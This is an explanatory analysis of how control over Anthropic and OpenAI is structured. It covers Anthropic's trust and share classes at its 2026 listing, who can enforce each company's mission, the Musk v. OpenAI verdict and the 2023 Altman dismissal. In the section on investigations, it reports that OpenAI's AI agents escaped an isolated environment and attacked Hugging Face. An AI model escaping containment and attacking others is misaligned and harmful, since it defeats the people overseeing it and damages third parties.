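Press reports differ on how many of the seven directors the trust chooses. Reuters counted four, while the Associated Press described three, plus a seventh director who needs the consent of a board committee. Anthropic states in both filings that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and that these directors will be a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four, so the disputed seat must be a Class T seat. Most likely, the trust picks all four directors but needs the committee's agreement for one of them. Mowshowitz also found that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest.

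On that reading, the seats work like this:

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can veto the choice | Who removes the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Class T seats | The trust | Nobody | The trust |
| One Class T seat | The trust | A board committee | Generally the trust |
| Three other seats | Class F and Class A holders, voting together | The founders, if they agree among themselves | Class F and Class A holders, voting together |

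The veto matters because the trust has a majority only with the fourth seat. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters report, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating and governance committee. If this is the committee whose consent the trust needs, a founder has a say in whether the trust gets its majority.

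### How the founders vote, and when their power ends

The members of Founder LLC are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide an ordinary question.

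Some decisions need more than four votes. If the founders can't agree, Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. This leaves the decision to the other stockholders. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60 percent of the Class F votes, and it passes.

The founders also own ordinary shares. A second article titled *Anthropic IPO*, from Financial Express, reports that these shares give each founder 1.6 percent of the total vote after the listing. Together with Class F, the seven founders have about 61 percent when they vote the same way.

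The founders could keep most of this power after selling nearly all their stock. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a founder may sell or give away 98 percent of the stock held at the listing before losing a vote in Founder LLC. Each founder had roughly 240 million shares, counting options, so the remaining 2 percent would be worth about $400 million at the offering price. If all seven kept only that much, they would together own about 0.25 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares and still control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

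The rule sensibly lets the founders give shares to charity without losing control of the company. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. But the rule weakens the usual reason for trusting a controlling founder, which is that he loses money if he runs the company badly. A founder with $400 million still has a lot to lose, but much less than one with $20 billion.

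Class F can end if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then starts a 450-day period, after which it takes back the share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. The trust would keep Class T, and the Class A holders would elect the other directors.

Those investors still couldn't replace their directors quickly. KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust would have the strongest position at Anthropic from then on.

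### If the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose the trustees believe a new model is too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei wants to release it anyway.

1. The trustees can advise the board, but they can't order a delay.
2. If the Class T directors won't act, the trust can remove them and elect others. It may need a committee's consent for one seat.
3. The four new directors can outvote the other three. They can delay the model or dismiss Amodei as chief executive.
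4. The founders can keep Amodei on the board, because they control the election of the other three directors, but they can't win a board vote with three seats.
5. The founders can ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The trust succeeds at the fourth step but may fail at the fifth. The committee could also stop it earlier by refusing to approve the trust's candidate. If the seat then stayed empty, the board could split three to three. A tied motion fails, so Amodei would keep his job.

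After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But a majority of Anthropic's board can also dismiss its chief executive. The structure makes a sudden dismissal less likely, since the trustees would first have to find directors willing to do it.

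### If public investors oppose the trust

Now suppose the Class T directors delay a profitable model for a year, Anthropic's share price halves, and public investors want new directors.

Investors can't remove the Class T directors, however many Class A shares they own. They could win the other three seats if the founders failed to agree and Class F followed the Class A vote. They would need a majority of all Class A votes cast, and the founders hold more than a fifth of that class. Even then, the trust's four directors would outnumber the investors' three.

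A takeover bidder could buy every Class A share and still be unable to choose most of the board. A merger needs the board's approval, which the trust's directors could refuse. Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, a summary of a CNBC report.

The trust can't force a sale on the stockholders either, because they would have to approve a merger in a separate vote, where the founders could defeat it.

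### If public investors oppose both

When the trust and the founders agree, they choose all seven directors. On general matters, investors other than the founders have about 39 percent of the vote, so the founders can outvote them even if they all vote together. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Class A buyers can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

Delaware law still gives Class A holders a separate vote on any charter amendment that would weaken the special rights of their class. The founders therefore couldn't give public investors a smaller share of the dividends than other stockholders without that vote. But the rule doesn't help investors who object to a safety decision, because slowing down a product doesn't change the rights attached to their shares. Those investors can sell their shares, and large holders can try to sue the directors.

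This also protects Anthropic from its investors if the trust and founders agree on something reckless. Investors worried about an accident might want the company to slow down, and they would lose that vote by the same margin. Anthropic's structure gives power to particular people on the assumption that they will care more about the mission than investors would. If that assumption is wrong, outsiders have no vote they can use to correct it.

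### Who can change or end the trust?

A trust that nobody could change would be risky, because no stockholder elects the trustees and they lose no money when they make a mistake. Delaware's rule on class votes would normally let the trust block any charter amendment that weakened Class T, because it holds the only share in that class. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

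Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and his co-authors argued in a 2026 paper that investors' power to end the trust is an advantage, and there is a good case for this. Trustees can be wrong about which models are dangerous, use their position to reward friends, or become inattentive. Investors who have no remedy for this will pay less for the shares. A discount of 5 percent on the new shares Anthropic sold in its IPO would have cost it about $4 billion, which it could have spent on safety research. A high voting threshold also makes it hard for investors to end the trust over an ordinary disagreement. If ending it took 80 percent of the votes, holders of just over 20 percent could prevent that.

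The opposing view is that investors' power to end the trust weakens the mission when it most needs protection. The trust is supposed to make decisions that cost investors money. If a decision costs them little, they won't bother to end the trust, but if it costs them hundreds of billions of dollars, they may gather enough votes to do so despite the high threshold. Trustees might also approve a dangerous model because they expect to lose their powers if they try to stop it, even if investors never vote.

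Nobody yet has the evidence to tell whether bad trustees or greedy investors are the greater danger, because the trust has never had a public fight with investors.

Public investors no longer seem able to overrule the trust on their own. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders do so "with the employees". Employees vote on such matters through Class E, and he explains that their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Outside investors can't reach a majority of the general vote without the founders. The IPO documents therefore keep a remedy for bad trustees but appear to give it to insiders, which only partly answers the argument for investor power.

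Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges gives the most influence to people who won't personally keep the money from those shares, so they have less reason to end the trust for profit. But they may still want their chosen charities to receive as much as possible, and they may be loyal to the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, staff who held valuable equity joined the campaign that brought Altman back. Founders and employees are most likely to unite against a trust that dismissed a popular chief executive, and at Anthropic they apparently have a legal way to defeat it.

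Class E expires when Class F does. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T disappears or passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because the balancing duty leaves directors so much freedom. Dropping PBC status would be harder. It normally requires approval from both the board and the stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block it.

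### How the trust differs from a charity

The trust does one of the jobs that the OpenAI Foundation does, which is to choose directors. It has none of the foundation's wealth.

| | Charity that controls a company | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Exempt on most income | Class T produces no income to tax |
| Claim on the company's assets | Whatever its shares are worth | None |
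| Public supervision | IRS and state attorney general | No routine supervision as a charity, unless a court treats it as one |
| Cap on business holdings | 20% of voting stock for a private foundation; none for most public charities | Probably none |

Anthropic describes the trust as a body of independent trustees, not as a tax-exempt charity. A tax exemption would be worth little to the trust because its Class T stock pays no dividends and has no economic rights to sell. The trust also doesn't need tax-deductible donations to keep its votes.

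**Assets.** If someone bought Anthropic for $2 trillion, the trust would receive nothing for its Class T stock. Its trustees therefore have no financial reason to prefer a high bid or a fast release, while the OpenAI Foundation gains billions when OpenAI's value rises. But the public also has no property at stake in Anthropic. The attorneys general could treat the OpenAI nonprofit's control as a charitable asset, but if Anthropic's founders and employees ended the trust, there would probably be no charity to compensate.

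Anthropic has a wholly owned "public benefit subsidiary", which holds about 847 million of its shares. These were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, or just under 5 percent of the company after counting options and similar rights. Each time the share price rises by another 50 percent, the board can add up to 2 percent more. But because Anthropic owns the subsidiary, the company's board has the final say over it. The shares carry no votes, and the trust gets no money or power from them.

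**Supervision.** State attorneys general generally don't supervise trusts with non-charitable purposes. It is less certain whether Anthropic's trust is one of these. Under state law, that depends on the trust's purpose as well as what its creators call it, and a court might well consider the long-term benefit of humanity a charitable purpose. For now, the public learns about the trust mostly from Anthropic's disclosures to the securities regulator.

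A private foundation couldn't hold Class T for long, because a share that elects four of seven directors counts as 57 percent of the voting stock, almost three times the 20 percent cap. Section 4947 of the tax code also applies the cap to some trusts that aren't tax-exempt, but only if their assets are devoted to charity and someone has taken a charitable deduction for them. A share with no economic rights gives a donor almost nothing to deduct, so the cap very likely doesn't apply to the trust.

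A public charity could have held Class T without facing the cap. A regulator would then have had a duty to protect the charity's control, but the charity would have had to make public filings and keep passing a public support test. Anthropic instead used a purpose trust, which is simpler but easier for its own insiders to change.

### The terms of the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced its S-1 filing on October 26. The company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10 and priced the offering at $83 on November 18. Trading began the next day under the symbol ANT. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that individual investors could get up to 20 percent of the shares.

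About 956 million of the shares were new and raised roughly $79.4 billion for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Almost all the rest came from the seven founders, who each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million at the final price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale.

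The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including options and similar rights. The first trade was at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price. Most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders can't sell for up to a year. Exceptions let employees sell some shares from the first day.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The share structure makes it easier to keep this promise when stockholders object. It offers less protection against suppliers and lenders, who can put pressure on a company without having votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly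 all for computing power and infrastructure, and that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised over $100 billion more. It could therefore afford to delay a model for several months. A delay of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power, regardless of who had elected its board.

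## Who can enforce the mission, and what has happened when it was tested?

State attorneys general and a controlling charity or trust have the strongest powers to hold an AI company to its mission. The IRS can punish a charity but can't run it. Donors usually have no right to sue, and a PBC's stockholders can sue but will rarely win. Members of the public have no claim, even if the mission is to protect them.

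### The IRS

The IRS can demand a charity's records, tax its insiders on unfair deals and revoke its exemption. If the IRS revoked the OpenAI Foundation's exemption and the foundation then sold $1 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $210 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. That money would come out of its charitable programmes. The IRS can't remove directors, so those who caused the problem would keep their seats.

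The threat of revocation is more useful than revocation because a charity may settle with the IRS and agree to change its governance to keep its exemption. But tax law makes audits confidential, so someone who reports a charity to the IRS usually doesn't learn the outcome.

The IRS is also poorly suited to protecting any particular mission, since it generally accepts any valid charitable purpose. It has no authority over a PBC's mission, because a PBC is an ordinary taxpayer.

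### State attorneys general

An attorney general can demand a charity's documents and sue its directors for breach of duty. The attorney general can also ask a court to remove the directors, make them repay what the charity lost, or cancel a deal. The OpenAI Foundation answers to two attorneys general because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. Both used this authority in 2025 to get OpenAI to accept conditions without going to court.

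Nobody can force an attorney general to act, though. Most are elected politicians with many other duties, and they may hesitate to sue one of their state's most valuable companies. Their powers over charities also don't cover a business that no charity owns or controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, couldn't use them to make Anthropic's directors give more weight to safety unless a court decided that Anthropic's trust was charitable.

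### Donors

Donors usually can't sue a charity for ignoring the purpose of a completed gift. They can protect themselves by putting conditions in a written agreement, such as a requirement that the charity return the money if it stops publishing its research. Some courts have let donors enforce such conditions.

California also allows the attorney general to authorise a private person to bring a case on the public's behalf. In April 2025, Bonta declined to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Musk still got to trial by arguing that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust, which would have required it to use them for the purpose he intended.

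### A controlling charity or trust

A charity or trust that elects a company's directors can replace them without going to court. Enforcing the mission is harder if the charity does nothing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, explains that typically only a nonprofit's directors and the attorney general can sue to enforce its fiduciary duties.

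This gives the OpenAI Foundation's two independent directors, Kolter and Christiano, more leverage than their votes alone do. Their colleagues could outvote them nine to two, but either of them could in principle sue those colleagues. Suing would be expensive and isolating, and a director would probably go to the attorney general first.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees. Anthropic's legal advisers have written that the trust agreement allows suits by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that investors might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company do something unsafe and profitable.

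### Stockholders and section 367

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the three interests. Stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

| Company | Total value of its shares | Smallest stake that can sue | As a percentage |
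|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | $1 trillion | $20 billion | 2% |
| Listed | $1 trillion | $2 million | 0.0002% |
| Listed | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| Listed | $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

Anthropic's listing therefore changed who could sue its directors. Just before the listing, a suit required 2 percent of the company, worth roughly $22 billion, so only its largest investors and founders could have sued without joining other shareholders. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough to sue.

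OpenAI is still unlisted. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2 percent stake is worth $25 billion. Microsoft and the foundation each own more than that, but Microsoft has little reason to object if the company puts profit ahead of its mission, and the foundation can replace the directors instead of suing.

Owning enough stock lets a stockholder sue, but the stockholder must still prove the case. For example, a pension fund with $3 million of stock in a listed AI company could sue if it believed that the company's directors had released a dangerous model without considering the public.

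1. The fund would normally sue on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call a derivative action. It must have owned stock when the directors made the decision.
2. It must first ask the board to bring the claim, or give specific reasons why the directors couldn't judge such a request fairly.
3. It must allege facts that put the directors outside the safe harbour in section 365(b), for instance that they never looked at the safety tests. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* failed at this point.
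4. If it wins, the court can order the directors to reconsider. They could study all three interests properly and release the model again.
5. If the court awards damages, the company gets them, and the fund gains only through its tiny share of the company. Most PBC charters will rule out damages anyway unless a director had a conflict of interest.

So a stock exchange listing lets many more people sue but doesn't increase what they can win. The most likely benefit is access to information, because any stockholder with a proper purpose, however small their stake, can ask to inspect a Delaware corporation's board minutes and the papers its directors received. A board that knows this has a reason to discuss the mission before it decides.

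OpenAI's charter may let stockholders sue without meeting section 367's 2 percent ownership requirement. That section applies to lawsuits that enforce the balancing duty, but the charter bars OpenAI's directors from balancing interests when they decide safety questions. A stockholder who accused them of considering profit in a safety decision would therefore be suing to enforce the charter, not the balancing duty. No court appears to have ruled on this.

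### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. They had clear legal authority to do it, and no investor had a vote. One of them later said the goal was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 700 threatened to move to Microsoft, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and his co-authors summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

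No court overturned the dismissal. The board kept its legal control throughout, but that control only let it decide who ran the company. The board couldn't make engineers stay or make Microsoft keep helping. If the 700 employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company of about 70 people, while Microsoft continued the same work with no charity overseeing it. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that giving in was less harmful.

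The episode doesn't prove that every board would lose such a fight. The directors gave employees little explanation, and some of them may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the secrecy. A board that could point to a specific dangerous model might keep far more of its employees.

The defeat also had a lasting effect on who holds the legal power. Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of those who now sit on both OpenAI boards joined after Altman's return.

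### Can employees and partners push a company off its mission?

*Amoral Drift* offers a general explanation for the board's defeat, beginning with a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed for listed companies.

1. A bidder offers a high price for a company, which he plans to make more profitable by doing something harmful, such as polluting more.
2. Each small stockholder dislikes the harm but knows that his few shares won't decide the outcome, so he takes the money.
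3. The company's board expects this. To keep the share price up and the bidder away, it does the harmful thing itself.

Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Their remedies take power away from ordinary stockholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. According to the Harvard chapter, ordinary stockholders may have been the wrong group to guard against.

The chapter calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they have a large stake in future profits and the company can't do without them. An engineer on a fixed salary has some reason to prefer a cautious employer, because he loses his job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Stock reverses that incentive. In February 2024, investors bought employees' stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion about a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, $1 million of stock at the lower valuation was worth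 about $2.8 million at the higher one. During the crisis over Altman, some investors had considered valuing OpenAI's stock at zero.

A company can carry on when an ordinary investor who dislikes a decision sells his shares, but it may not survive if most of its engineers leave or its main supplier of computing power withdraws. Taking away investors' votes does not remove that risk. Being a PBC would not have made OpenAI safer in 2023 either, since employees could have walked out on a PBC's board just as easily.

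This account seems right about who had leverage at OpenAI, but less certain about what they wanted. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside the company, and nobody can tell how far the employees were motivated by money and how far by loyalty. Employees also sometimes leave because of the mission. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a stated commitment to safety. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to support Musk's case against OpenAI.

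The chapter considers two ways to change the incentives. One is to pay staff in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and a dangerous mistake might not show up until long after staff had received the shares.

The other is to raise money with bonds that the company repays only if it fails its social goals. If it borrowed $1 billion this way and then dropped the mission, everyone with stock, including the engineers, would share a $1 billion loss. The company could also use the cash to pay staff and suppliers, and give them less stock. Lenders who would accept losing their money when the company meets its social goals are hard to find. Philanthropists might lend a few billion dollars on those terms, but the large AI companies need far more.

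### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the most direct attempt so far to have a court enforce OpenAI's original mission. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business for private gain, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the reorganisation and remove both men from their jobs. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

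After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

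The court had split the trial into liability and remedies phases. Schrager, a reporter for the Daily Journal, writes that the verdict interrupted the first remedies witness. That expert had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

Fortune (2026) describes the time limit for suing as three years, though it seems to have differed between the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Musk could not sue on a claim if the harm behind it came before its cut-off date. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the first date fits a three-year limit and the second fits a two-year limit.

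The verdict form told jurors to stop if they found a claim too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese account of the case, explains. They therefore never decided:

- whether OpenAI and its leaders broke a charitable trust
- whether anyone enriched himself unjustly
- whether Microsoft helped OpenAI abandon its purpose

OpenAI won the case Musk brought against it, but the court did not rule on whether the company's conversion was lawful.

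On May 19 Musk asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. Normally he would have to wait until the judge resolved the rest of the case, which is about competition. As of August 2026 the judge had not granted the request, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remained. Musk's AI company has gone to the appeals court against OpenAI in a separate case about trade secrets.

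The result shows that time limits work badly for this kind of dispute. OpenAI changed over many years, in steps that each looked modest. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show harm, but waiting until the pattern is obvious may be too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is another reason he matters more than donors do.

### Which investigations concern the charitable mission?

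Several public bodies were investigating OpenAI by late 2026, but most of them weren't asking whether it had kept faith with its charitable purpose.

The largest group is a coalition of 42 state attorneys general, whose investigation became public in June, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, users' health data, and the company's treatment of children and older people. These are consumer protection questions that the attorneys general could ask any technology company, whether or not a charity controls it.

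California is separately investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. The inquiry will concern the charitable mission if Bonta asks whether the foundation's safety committee did its job. But California also has a law on the safety of advanced AI that applies to for-profit developers, and he could investigate the attack under that law alone.

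Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, to examine Altman's dealings with companies he partly owns before OpenAI lists its shares. Such dealings could also affect the mission, because if OpenAI overpaid one of those companies by $1 billion, a foundation with 26 percent of OpenAI would bear about $260 million of the loss. The SEC's job is to make sure that investors get accurate information, so it can make OpenAI disclose such a deal, but it doesn't judge whether the deal was good for humanity.

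| Who | Subject | Does it concern the charitable mission? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 state attorneys general | Advertising, user data, children | No |
| California's attorney general | The Hugging Face attack | Possibly, through the foundation's duty to oversee safety |
| Ten attorneys general, writing to the SEC | Altman's business interests | Indirectly |
| Federal Trade Commission | Safety incidents, privacy and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | No |

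The critics behind the report card raised the charity question more directly in a May 2026 letter to Bonta, arguing that the overlap between OpenAI's two boards leaves too few safeguards for independent oversight. Bonta can act on that complaint because he supervises the foundation, but the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, cannot.

### AI Now's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

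On November 19, 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* by Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University. Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of three AI developers with what each company did. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, Anthropic is a PBC with a trust, and OpenAI has changed form twice, so she can compare the companies with one another and OpenAI with its own earlier forms.

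She finds that the three companies behave similarly despite their different structures. All three say their AI should benefit humanity, but in her view they all choose money whenever the two conflict. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the study, she predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But she also expects listings to help campaigners, because public companies face shareholder activism and stricter accountability under securities law.

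Securities law could well be more useful than a suit under section 367. If a listed company falsely tells investors that it tests every model before release, those who lose money when the truth comes out can sue for damages without meeting section 367's ownership threshold. Activist shareholders at Anthropic can embarrass the board with a proposal at the annual meeting, but the founders have enough votes to defeat it.

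Lévesque's comparison is good evidence that an unusual legal form doesn't guarantee unusual behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of how much legal form affects behaviour, because it covers only three companies and they differ in too many other ways.

The companies also share pressures that could hide any effect of their legal structure. They compete for the same customers and engineers, and a company that slows down alone may lose both. The need for outside capital is a particularly weak explanation for Google, which funds its AI largely from its own profits, yet Lévesque finds the same outcome there. Competition may therefore matter more than fundraising.

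Founders choose their company's legal form, and those who worry about safety are more likely to set up a trust or a charity. If Anthropic behaved better than Google, the reason might therefore be its founders rather than its trust. The trust might also have stopped Anthropic from behaving worse, even if it behaved no better than Google.

Studying OpenAI over time removes some of these differences, but the company changed its legal form because it needed money, so one can't treat the new form as the cause of more commercial behaviour. OpenAI created its capped-profit business in 2019 because donations wouldn't pay for its computers, and it replaced that structure in 2025 because investors wanted ordinary stock. These changes do support Lévesque in another way, since a legal form is a weak restraint if a company can change it to raise money.

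Outsiders can see when a company launches a profitable product, but they usually don't learn that a committee has delayed a model. Any study of public conduct will therefore tend to overestimate how often companies put profit ahead of their mission.

### Cases where the legal form changed the outcome

A better test is whether a decision would have gone differently under another legal form. OpenAI's reorganisation is the clearest example at an AI company. Its December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and investors would have been content with that. The nonprofit kept control after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, which they could do because a charity owned the rights at stake. Google could reorganise its AI business without asking any attorney general whether this served a charitable purpose.

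Musk's lawsuit and public criticism may also have contributed. The investors got most of what they wanted, since the caps on their profits disappeared. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that financial interests win every conflict.

The delays that Kolter's committee imposed on two models are weaker evidence. A safety team at an ordinary company can also delay a product, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its managers would have waited anyway. Hershey is a stronger case, though it has nothing to do with AI. Pennsylvania's attorney general could step in to stop the 2002 sale because the seller was a charity.

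Fried and his co-authors also describe a case where directors charged with protecting a mission made things worse, by their own standards, by using their power. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors. In July 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

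Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, although the directors had wanted to end those sales. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and his co-authors write that guardians can be "worse than useless", in a paper quoted by EIN Presswire. They think this was true at OpenAI in 2023, because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to let a large majority of stockholders dismiss them, as Anthropic does.

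The evidence is thin because it comes from only two failures, and both had particular causes. There were also many other reasons for Unilever's share price to fall. It is especially hard to know whether OpenAI became less safe than it would have been if the board had never acted. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case is a useful correction to the idea that guardians fail only by being too timid.

The Ben & Jerry's dispute also suggests that governing documents should give those who protect the mission a say over transfers of important rights. The company's directors could speak for the mission, but Unilever could still transfer those rights. OpenAI's foundation is better protected here, because the company can't sell control or its material assets without the foundation's written consent.
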